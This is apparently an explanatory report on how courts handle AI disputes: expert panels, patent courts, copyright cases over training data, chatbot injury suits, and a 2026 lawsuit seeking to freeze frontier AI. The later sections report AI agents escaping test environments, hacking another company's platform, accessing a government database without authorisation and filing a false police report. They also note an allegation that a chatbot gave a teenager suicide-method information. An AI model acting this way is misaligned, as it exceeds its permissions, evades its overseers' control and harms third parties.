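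Justice Brett Kavanaugh had a similar concern. Companies had warned that a ruling against Google would disrupt the digital economy, and he said that Congress could take this into account but that "we are not equipped" to do so. A tutorial on recommendation algorithms would have helped the justices understand YouTube, but it would not have helped them decide how much disruption to accept in return for compensating victims, which was a policy choice they were declining to make. Three months later the Court sent the case back without ruling on Section 230. This restraint also had a drawback, because Congress has not settled the question either, and in the meantime platforms keep the broad protection that lower courts have given them.

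### The breast implant panel

In the 1990s thousands of women claimed that silicone breast implants had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Sam Pointer, a federal judge in Alabama, took charge of the pretrial stages of the federal lawsuits in 1992, and they eventually numbered more than 27,000. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) describes how he handled the science.

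A manufacturer suggested a neutral panel of experts in 1994, but Pointer refused because it would be expensive and the science was changing quickly. By 1996 judges in New York and Oregon had begun looking for their own experts. The plaintiffs' lawyers, who feared that a series of local panels would exhaust their resources, asked Pointer for a national one. He agreed in May, and by September he had used Rule 706 to appoint an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist. He asked them whether the published research gave a scientific basis for concluding that implants caused the diseases, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with their answer.

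The panel reported in November 1998. The epidemiologist found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases, and her colleagues reached compatible conclusions from laboratory and clinical research. In April 1999 lawyers for both sides questioned the four experts on video for eight days, so that courts around the country could use their testimony.

Meanwhile, Robert Jones, the judge in Oregon, had gone ahead with a faster and cheaper version. After a "science day" tutorial, he appointed four technical advisers to help him decide whether the plaintiffs' experts met the *Daubert* test.

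| | Oregon advisers | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Task | Advise one judge on which experts to admit | Give testimony for use in trials across the country |
| Time | About four months | About three years |
| Cost | About $76,000 | About $1 million, plus over $1 million for lawyers to represent the experts |
| Who paid | The parties | Mostly the federal courts, with the parties paying for the lawyers |

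The national panel's report changed the litigation. Claims that implants had caused disease throughout the body largely dropped out of settlement negotiations, and the amounts paid fell. Judges cited the report when they excluded experts who blamed the implants. One jury awarded $10 million after being barred from hearing the panel's findings, but the trial judge overturned the verdict for lack of reliable evidence. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific body, published a review that agreed with both groups of experts, so the courts appear to have got the science right.

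They had also got it late. Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, had filed for bankruptcy in 1995, before Pointer appointed anyone. Most panel members thought firmer deadlines would have let them finish in a year. One member also had an embarrassing conflict of interest, having asked a defendant to help pay for an unrelated conference. Pointer found the member's work unbiased but let the plaintiffs' lawyers question the member at length about the conflict.

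These panels are strong evidence that courts can learn difficult science, but judges seldom use this kind of help. Of the 118 judges in Jurs's survey who had ruled on whether an expert was reliable, nine had used an independent expert and four had used a special master. Reisinger (1998), in *Court-Appointed Expert Panels*, says judges were reluctant in the past because they respected the adversarial system, in which the parties are supposed to produce the evidence. Money is another obstacle. The federal judiciary refused Jones's request to pay for his advisers.

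Pointer's panel could take three years because the implants didn't change in that time. A panel that took that long over a frontier model would probably report after the developer had replaced the model. The Oregon approach looks better suited to AI, particularly for a narrow question such as whether a company ran the safety tests it had promised. Hooper and colleagues note that many cases would need only one neutral expert. However, a quick search for experts depends heavily on whom the judge knows, as when Jones chose his with the help of a medical professor who was his first cousin.

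### Specialised patent courts

Judges can also gain expertise by hearing similar cases repeatedly. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit has heard nearly all American patent appeals since 1982. In 2011 Congress tried specialisation at the trial level too, with a ten-year pilot programme that steered patent cases in fourteen districts to judges who wanted them. Lamar Smith, a Republican congressman who supported the idea, said judges would improve with practice.

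The legal reporter Ryan Davis writes that the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, found that pilot judges' cases moved a little faster. But the Federal Circuit upheld an "overwhelming" share of patent decisions whether or not a pilot judge had made them. This is an imperfect test of accuracy, since it measures agreement with the appeals court and covers only appealed cases. Still, it gives little reason to expect that a few years of extra practice would make judges much more accurate.

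A specialised court can also become slow. The patent law firm Sterne Kessler reports that the Federal Circuit's median time to decide an appeal kept rising in 2025.

Critics worry more that specialist judges develop a narrow outlook. Judges who spend much of their time on patents may come to value patents more highly than the competition that patents restrict. The Federal Circuit ordered infringers to stop in almost every case that a patent holder won, until the Supreme Court rejected this practice in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). Companies that regularly appear before a specialised court also have a strong interest in who its judges are. Congress reduced these dangers by giving the Federal Circuit other work, including trade disputes and veterans' claims.

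Europe's Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023, can include technical experts as judges on its panels. These "technically qualified" judges have a degree and experience in the relevant field, such as biotechnology or electrical engineering, and sit alongside judges trained in law. The court aims to hold the final hearing in each case within about a year. A technical judge can question the parties' expert witnesses as an equal, but the parties cannot cross-examine the judge. Many technical judges work part-time and also practise as patent attorneys, so the court has to guard against conflicts of interest.

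### Proposals for an AI tribunal

In *Law at the speed of innovation*, US magistrate judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2025) argues for a specialised AI tribunal. In her view, generalist judges with crowded dockets cannot study every new technology in detail. One of her models is the commission that has decided disputes over workplace safety citations since the 1970s. She also suggests a tribunal that hears private disputes when both sides consent, or one that answers technical questions from ordinary courts without binding them.

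The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed something similar in the 1960s. In his "science court", scientists on opposing sides of a public controversy would argue before a panel of neutral scientists, who would rule on the facts and leave the policy to elected politicians. The idea attracted official interest in the 1970s, but no government set up a permanent court. Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so cleanly. A panel asked to rule on whether a frontier model was "safe" would face the same problem. It could measure how often the model helps with a dangerous request, but someone else would have to decide what rate is acceptable.

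Broad-scope AI is harder to assign to a specialised court than patents are, because disputes about this one technology fall under many bodies of law. Patent judges see many technologies, from drugs to phone antennas, but they apply the same body of law to all of them. A chatbot's false statement about a politician raises questions of defamation, its bad medical advice may raise questions of negligence, and its role in rejecting a job applicant falls under discrimination law. A judge who understood language models perfectly might know little about any of these areas of law. Dominguez Braswell concedes that AI's "sheer breadth" may make an arrangement like the workplace safety commission inadequate.

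Lawyers would also fight over whether a case belonged in the AI court before anyone heard the merits, because a large share of lawsuits will involve AI somewhere as it spreads into ordinary work. A narrow definition of the court's jurisdiction would leave most AI harms with generalist judges, and a broad one would bring in so many kinds of cases that the specialist judges would eventually become generalists too.

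Her suggestion that the tribunal give non-binding answers to technical questions avoids most of this. A judge in a malpractice case could ask the tribunal whether an update had made a diagnostic model less accurate, then decide under ordinary medical law whether the hospital should have noticed. Judges would have to ask for this help, which they have rarely done under Rule 706. If the tribunal were permanent and had its own budget, they would at least not have to find experts or settle who pays them.

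## Making law one case at a time

A court can rule only on the disputes that people bring to it, however well its judges understand AI. American judges still make much law this way. Their decisions built the common law, which governs most claims over injuries, contracts and property. Copyright rests on a statute, but Congress left judges to decide case by case what counts as "fair use", the copying that needs no permission. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024) therefore treats lawsuits over AI training as a form of AI regulation.

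### How a ruling becomes a precedent

A federal lawsuit begins with a complaint. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it, often by arguing that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if every allegation were true. If the case survives, each side can demand documents and sworn answers from the other in a stage called discovery. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the grounds that the important facts are not in dispute. Without such a ruling, the case goes to trial.

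A trial judge's ruling binds only the parties. Other judges may find it persuasive, but even a colleague in the same courthouse is free to disagree. A higher court sets binding precedent when it decides an appeal and publishes its reasons. Most federal appeals courts cover regions called circuits, so a decision of the Third Circuit binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware but not those in New York or California. The Supreme Court can bind the whole country, but it picks its cases and often waits until the circuits disagree. Injury claims usually fall under state law, which each state's highest court has final authority to interpret.

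Many cases end before they reach an appeals court. A judge may dismiss one because the plaintiff sued in the wrong place or waited too long. The parties may settle, and a company that fears an unfavourable precedent has a reason to pay extra to settle. If trial judges give conflicting answers and nobody appeals, later judges can follow whichever they prefer.

### The fight over training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. The companies say training is fair use because models learn from the works instead of reproducing them, while publishers call it unlicensed copying that produces a competitor (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). In April 2025, a dozen similar cases went to one judge, Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The parties asked him in September 2026 to rule without a trial.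 By mid-November he had not done so, and OpenAI had kept releasing models in the meantime.

| Date | *New York Times v. OpenAI* | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | The Times sues | GPT-4 Turbo is a month old |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's request to dismiss parts of the case is pending | GPT-4o |
| April 2025 | Stein receives the combined cases | o3 |
| August 2025 | Discovery continues | GPT-5 |
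| September–November 2026 | The parties seek summary judgment, and Stein accepts 56 briefs from outsiders | GPT-6.2 Astra |

Two judges in California reached the question sooner. Fair use depends on four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books was fair use, because it used them for a very different purpose. The authors who sued feared that the model would produce competing books, but Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library, and he held that this was not fair use.

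Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works far faster than schoolchildren could. Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued had offered almost no evidence of such harm. Chhabria wrote that the ruling meant only that these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments", not that Meta's training was lawful.

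No appeals court will review *Bartz* and resolve the two judges' disagreement. Alsup had let the authors sue on behalf of a class that eventually covered about 480,000 books. The law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for most infringed works, depending largely on how blameworthy the copying was, so a trial could have cost Anthropic from $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The settlement compensates authors for past piracy but sets no binding rule about training.

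The first appellate ruling came from an older case about a different kind of AI. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search engine using memos derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which summarise points in court opinions. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had refused Ross a licence, and it sued Ross in May 2020. Judge Stephanos Bibas decided in 2023 that a jury should consider fair use, but he postponed the trial two days before it was due to start. In February 2025 he decided the question himself and ruled against Ross. The Third Circuit upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the appellate judges misapplied the doctrine of merger, which denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways.

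### Delay

*Ross* took more than six years to produce a precedent, and the company had closed long before the case ended. *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that by the time courts settle a point about AI, the technology will have "evolved beyond recognition". It also expects large companies to benefit because, unlike small ones, they can afford years of legal fees.

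In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) uses the docket, the numbered list of filings in a case, to measure the delay. Early in 2026, the docket in the Times case grew from filing 1,082, a demand for output logs from Microsoft's Copilot, to filing 1,266, a letter about questioning one expert. Meanwhile, Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled to nearly $20 billion in the first three months of that year.

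The harm from delay varies with the legal question. Developers still train models on huge quantities of other people's writing, as they did in 2023, so a late ruling on fair use would still be useful. Delay matters more when a case depends on the design of a particular product. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, while families were still suing over conversations with it.

Courts do not always move this slowly. Alsup ruled on training ten months after the authors sued Anthropic, while Congress has passed no law on the subject. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. Courts are slow compared with AI companies, but much less so compared with legislatures.

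### Unrepresentative cases

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that deciding a real dispute can make a judge worse at writing a general rule. Because the facts are vivid, the judge tends to assume they are typical and wants above all to reach a fair result for the people in court. But the rule will also govern many other people whose circumstances are different.

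Solow-Niederman applies this to AI with an example from *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. The complaint shows a photograph of footballers beside a generated picture with a player's leg bent unnaturally and a blurred Getty watermark. The generated picture is memorable, and its ugliness might influence a court even though it has little to do with the legal test for copying. The watermark matters mainly to Getty's trademark claim, and no other generative AI suit then included one.

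*Ross* is also an odd case on which to base law for chatbots. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, notes that Ross's system did not generate text, that headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and that Ross competed directly with Westlaw. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz reports that Judge Bibas decided without an expert that Ross's material resembled the headnotes, because he used them himself. Judges are unlikely to know the contents of a chatbot's training data as well.

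The Third Circuit seems to have seen the danger. It described *Ross* as an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, and stressed that the case did not concern generative AI. Solow-Niederman recommends this kind of restraint when a court is the first to consider a new technology. But a narrow ruling leaves most of the law unsettled. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected to argue about the ruling's reach almost immediately.

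The people who sue are unrepresentative too. Solow-Niederman found that most of the generative AI cases private parties had brought by October 2023 were in northern California, and that many of the plaintiffs were well-resourced authors, artists or companies. People who have small losses, or can't afford a lawyer, are much less likely to shape the law. Solow-Niederman proposes more litigation from a wider range of people, so that no single case dominates. That could work if somebody paid for it, but it would add to the courts' workload.

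Vivid cases can influence legislatures too. Congress wrote Section 230, which limits websites' legal liability, in response to two early lawsuits. One appeals court then read it broadly in *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), and other courts still follow that reading. Both the statute and the precedent still apply, though the internet has changed greatly since the 1990s.

### Problems with too many sides

Lon Fuller, a Harvard legal philosopher, described a deeper limit on courts in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). He thought a lawsuit is fair because the people it affects can present evidence and arguments. This no longer works for what he called a polycentric problem, where deciding one point changes the right answer to many others. He compared such a problem to a spider's web, where pulling one strand shifts the tension in all the others. One of his examples was a will that left a collection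 of paintings to two museums in equal shares. Giving one museum a particular painting may change the value of every other painting to both museums, so a judge cannot allocate the paintings one by one.

Paying for training data is a polycentric problem. If developers needed a licence for every work, authors might earn more, but small developers might not be able to afford them, and large publishers might gain at the expense of individual writers. The right price for news would depend on how much developers paid for books and what rules other countries adopted. A judge can decide whether OpenAI infringed the Times's rights but has no obvious way to design a market for training data.

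Some of the absent parties can present their views in outside briefs. Librarians, computer scientists and investors are among those who have written to Stein. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. The foundation argued that training ChatGPT was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't. Such advice may improve a ruling, but Stein still has to rule on the claims in front of him.

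The parties to an earlier dispute attempted more. Authors and publishers sued Google in 2005 for scanning library books, then negotiated a settlement that would have let Google sell digital copies of out-of-print works and share the income. Judge Denny Chin rejected it in 2011, partly because he thought Congress should decide what to do about books whose copyright owners nobody could find, but Congress never did. The courts eventually held that Google's searchable database was fair use, which ended the lawsuit but did not allow the sales the settlement had proposed.

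Fuller accepted that nearly every dispute has some polycentric elements and that what matters is how significant they are. His argument is therefore a weak objection to AI lawsuits in general. A court can decide well enough whether a company pirated books or misled its customers. The objection is much stronger when the remedy would require a judge to set prices or redesign an industry.

### What investment does to the answer

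Wilf-Townsend argues that delay can also change who wins. While the copyright cases continue, companies spend heavily on the assumption that training is legal, and other businesses come to depend on their products. The combined 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft exceeded Argentina's GDP. Most of the legal questions are close enough that a judge could write a respectable opinion either way, and few judges would choose the one that might wreck an industry.

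A judge might hesitate because of the sums at stake in the Times litigation. Rijo reports that the publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. If all of them qualified, the usual statutory damages would total between $8.1 billion and $1.62 trillion. The Justice Department added to the pressure in September, when it told Stein that training should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

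The record so far fits this theory. AI companies have lost over piracy, which they can stop without giving up their models, and in a case against Ross, a defunct start-up. Ross tried to invoke the industry's importance by telling the Third Circuit that fair use was "paramount" to national security (Bloomberg Law, *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case*, 2026), but it still lost. However, the record would be the same if judges had simply found the argument for fair use convincing. Wilf-Townsend hopes that the developers win on fair use but objects to the way delay helps them.

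Large investments do not always protect a defendant. Kodak had to stop selling instant cameras in 1986, ten years after Polaroid sued it over patents, even though millions of customers owned them. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that copyright rulings would stop AI development. He reasoned that if the products were worth as much as the companies expected, the companies could find a way to pay authors. Investment probably affects the remedy, and how broadly a judge is willing to rule, more than it affects which side wins.

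### When a chatbot is blamed for a death

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's chatbot app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* (Jamison and Chelle, 2026) takes the ruling as a sign that courts will treat AI systems as products whose makers may owe users a duty of care.

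The ruling was preliminary. The judge let product claims proceed over the app's design, such as its lack of reliable age checks, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. She was not ready to decide whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. *Garcia* gives other plaintiffs a useful opinion to cite, but it did not establish that the app caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed the free-speech question.

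*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using it for homework and later confided in it about suicide. His parents sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

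The breadth of the product makes *Raine* harder than *Garcia*. A court has to consider what reasonable care means for a system that helps with essays and also answers a teenager in crisis, and whether a different answer would have prevented the teenager's death. A jury's verdict would settle these questions only for the Raines and OpenAI, and a rule for California would require an appellate decision. The lawsuit may have affected OpenAI's conduct sooner, since the company introduced parental controls about a month after the filing.

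State attorneys general have also sued. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says its protections for young people lead the industry. These suits have not yet resolved any point of law, but they could avoid one of the hardest problems in the families' cases, because a state that proves a company misled consumers may not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. States can also demand product changes as a condition of settling, although such a settlement would again set no precedent.

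### The case for the courts

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of California's Supreme Court, defended the common law as a "default backstop" for AI in *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He points out that the law of injuries, contracts and property applies to AI without any new statute, which people who call AI unregulated forget. The main concepts of this law are deliberately open. A judge asks whether a company took reasonable care and could have foreseen the harm, and the answers can change as the technology does. *Garcia* supports his argument, since the judge could apply existing product law to a kind of app that hardly existed in 2019.

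Cuéllar also recognised that courts need facts to apply these concepts. A court can't judge whether it was reasonable to rely on an AI system without some account of how the system reached its answer. He wants explanations good enough for lawyers and informed members of the public to discuss and challenge a decision. Courts have not always required such explanations. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score in sentencing although neither the judge nor the defendant could see how the software calculated it.

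Discovery can supply some of the missing facts. In *Bartz*, it showed how Anthropic had acquired its books. In the Times litigation, OpenAI had to provide a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the sample, or roughly one per 830,000 conversations. The publishers may dispute how the expert counted, but before the lawsuit nobody outside the company could have checked these conversations.

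The public sees only part of this evidence. OpenAI's full brief, for example, is under seal. Companies may also resist disclosure. In July the news publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools for searching its training data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host's defamation suit, a federal judge ordered the company to name the members of one of its corporate entities. OpenAI went back to state court instead, Solow-Niederman reports. A statute requiring disclosure from every developer would be more dependable, but lawsuits can help legislators learn what to ask for.

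Courts can also act quickly when waiting would do serious harm. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened the company's business with the government and its contractors. Anthropic filed its challenges on 9 March, and within weeks a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction, an order that preserves the existing situation while a case continues. To grant one, a judge must find, among other things, that the party requesting it will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair.

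Those conditions make injunctions an unreliable substitute for faster trials. Music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 and soon asked for an injunction to keep song lyrics out of its training data. The case moved from Tennessee to California after a dispute over location, and in March 2025 a judge refused the request because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm. Even a successful injunction is provisional. Anthropic got protection from the government's label in weeks, but a lasting rule about when the government may use such a label would take much longer.

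### Faster cases

The simplest reform is for judges to decide the most important question first. Alsup ruled on fair use before he decided whether the authors could sue as a class, so both sides learned early where they stood. Wilf-Townsend urges judges to give more weight to a prompt answer and less to collecting every relevant fact. But in *Kadrey*, Chhabria suspected that the authors had a good argument about market harm for which they had not assembled the evidence, and a faster schedule would have given them even less time to do so.

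An early appeal can produce a binding answer before a case has finished. *Ross* reached the Third Circuit this way, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument for June 11 in 1st appeal* (2026) explains, but more than nineteen months passed between Bibas's ruling and the appeals court's decision. Congress could set deadlines. Its 2024 law on TikTok sent any challenge straight to an appeals court, and the Supreme Court gave the final ruling less than nine months after the law passed. That dispute was mainly about the Constitution, with few facts to establish. The same procedure might suit the question of whether chatbot output is protected speech, but it would work less well for fair use, which depends on evidence about markets.

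Grouping similar claims could save time too, but AI makes this difficult. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) explains that class actions are harder to bring when a system treats each person differently, as a chatbot does. Legislators could help by moving liability "upstream" to the developer, whose decisions affect all users alike. Much of the evidence in a suit over how a company trained or tested its model would then be the same for every plaintiff. Trials of a few sample cases could also guide settlements in the rest, provided the lawyers did not pick only their most sympathetic clients.

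Wilf-Townsend's other suggestions would leave less for lawsuits to decide. A legislature could set a clear rule for liability or protect companies that meet a defined standard, and an agency could write the detailed rules. These measures would probably save more time than any change in court procedure. Judges would also not have to design a licensing market, which is the part of the copyright dispute they are least suited to handle. But these measures depend on the legislature acting first, and courts are deciding these questions now largely because Congress has not acted.

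## Lawsuits over harm that has not yet happened

Writers, publishers and families who have sued AI companies mostly did so over harm they had already suffered. In November 2026 four American non-profits asked a California judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from building more capable models, partly because of disasters that such models might cause. Lawsuits would be a much stronger form of oversight if courts could block AI development to prevent future harm, but several long-standing legal rules make such orders hard to get.

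### Why courts wait for an injury

To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a court order could remedy. Someone who fears that the next model will help terrorists make a virus has no more at stake than anyone else, so a federal judge would dismiss the case. Future injuries sometimes count, but in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court required that the injury be "certainly impending". It ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared the government would intercept their calls did not have standing.

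Under the ripeness doctrine, courts do not decide disputes that depend on events that may never happen. If a developer announces that it will start training a medical model next spring, a lawsuit over bad advice the model might give is not ripe, because nobody knows what advice it will give or whether the developer will release it.

Causation is often hard to prove even after an injury. Suppose a criminal makes a poison with help from two chatbots, a search engine and a chemistry textbook. A victim who sues the maker of one chatbot usually has to show that the poisoning would probably not have happened without that chatbot. Someone who sues before any poisoning would have to predict what an unknown person will do with the chatbot.

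In most civil cases, a plaintiff must show that a claim is probably true, meaning that its chance of being true is above 50%. A 1% chance of an accident that kills a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, but no plaintiff could show that the accident will probably happen.

American judges have acted on uncertain risks when a statute required it. In the 1970s the Reserve Mining Company was dumping 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior, and asbestos-like fibres were found in Duluth's drinking water. A federal appeals court found in 1975 that nobody had shown the fibres would probably make people ill. It still ordered the company to stop, because the water pollution law covered discharges "endangering" health. The court gave the company time to build a disposal site on land. Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier models.

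### One victim, millions of victims or everyone

The rules work reasonably well when one person has been injured. A patient who followed a chatbot's bad advice can document a date, an illness and medical bills.

Lawsuits work less well against small harms spread over millions of people. If a company's chatbot misleads 20 million subscribers into paying $5 each for something useless, the company gains $100 million, and no subscriber will hire a lawyer over $5. Class actions exist for this situation, but every member who wants damages in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau's software had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers after comparing their names with a government list. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could claim damages for this error because the bureau had sent their reports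 to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because they had only faced a risk that the bureau would send theirs.

States can sue over widespread harm without finding anyone who lost a large sum. In Florida's case against OpenAI, the state's Attorney General relies on his authority to enforce consumer protection law in the public interest.

After a catastrophe, nearly everyone would have a claim, but the company responsible could not pay them all, and in the worst case no court would be left to hear them. A lawsuit is therefore most useful before the catastrophe happens, but that is also when legal rules make it hardest to bring one.

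### The suit against five AI developers

The non-profits, which include the consumer group Public Citizen, sued in San Francisco's state court on 12 November. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law lets a judge restrain anyone who "proposes to engage" in such practices, so its wording covers future conduct. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under it, but these plaintiffs are asking only for a court order.

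Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) describes five practices as unlawful. Two concern development: using AI to build ever better AI, and trying to create systems that equal or surpass human intelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control.

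The plaintiffs also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community, such as fouling a river. In 2017 a California appeals court used it to make former sellers of lead paint pay towards cleaning up old houses, but in that case the hazard already existed because the paint was on the walls.

Some of the harm in the AI case has happened too. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI took days to notice. The plaintiffs also cite one agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and another's false report to the Philadelphia police. They quote the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's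 Dario Amodei, who put the risk of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

People suing AI companies over future harm would have a better start than the plaintiffs in the best-known earlier attempt to prevent a global catastrophe in court. In 2008 two men asked a federal judge in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that "speculative fear of future harm" did not give them standing to sue. The physicists running the collider had insisted it was safe, whereas several leaders of AI companies have warned of disaster.

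According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, the plaintiffs' proposed order would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. It would also bar them from letting AI independently conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

### What stands in the plaintiffs' way

California's courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing, but since 2004 a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show a loss of money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports the non-profits' claim that they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. This may be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent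 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" in federal court, so the plaintiffs had good reason to sue in state court.

Plaintiffs may find it harder to show that the companies broke a law. Hacking statutes generally require intent, and OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack anyone. No statute bans the pursuit of superintelligence. The companies can also argue that California's legislature chose disclosure over a ban when it regulated frontier developers in 2025. The state's highest court has weakened this argument by holding that a statute protects a business practice from this kind of suit only if it clearly permits the practice or bars the suit.

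The judge could also decline to rule on the claim. California courts may refuse an Unfair Competition Law claim that would require them to make complex economic policy or run an industry, and ordering a freeze on frontier AI would come close to both. The companies may raise a free speech defence as well. OpenAI's use of that defence is already in dispute in a case about a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

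Before the non-profits filed their case, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported scepticism among lawyers about such lawsuits. A day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled. The plaintiffs seem unlikely to win the full freeze, even if the court lets part of the case proceed.

Florida's request is more modest and would let development continue under supervision. In September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. His office argued that the defendants had endorsed such limits themselves and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", a passage quoted in Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). The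 eight states that sued in October want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour long before a judge rules. The company also wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

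Developers who slow down together also risk antitrust suits. Some AI users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that their public pledge to "pace the frontier" unlawfully limits competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A binding order from a court or legislature would give the companies a much better defence than a voluntary agreement does.

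### Whether a judge could supervise a freeze

Courts have supervised technology companies before. In 2002, a federal judge approved a settlement that ended the government's antitrust case against Microsoft. It put three software experts in charge of monitoring the company and gave them access to its source code. The court's supervision lasted until 2011. But the settlement governed how Microsoft treated other firms and did not stop it from improving its software.

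A judge enforcing the AI order would have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model might be better at chemistry and worse at law. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work on a problem. An update that helps it resist hackers might also make it better at programming. If the companies had to ask permission for every doubtful change, the judge would have to do the work of a licensing agency without its staff.

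A limit on training compute would be easier to check, but it would only slow progress, not freeze it, because developers get more out of the same compute each year.

The order would also bind only the five developers in the lawsuit. Their competitors in the United States and China could continue, and if they caught up, the five developers would ask the judge to lift the freeze. A freeze is also what Fuller called a polycentric problem, because it would affect hospitals, investors and security teams that are not parties to the case.

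An order aimed at the proven incidents would be much easier to supervise. A judge could require outside checks on the barriers that contain agents during testing, require prompt reports of any escape, and appoint a special master to inspect the results. This would address the harm for which the plaintiffs have the best evidence, but not most of the future dangers they describe.
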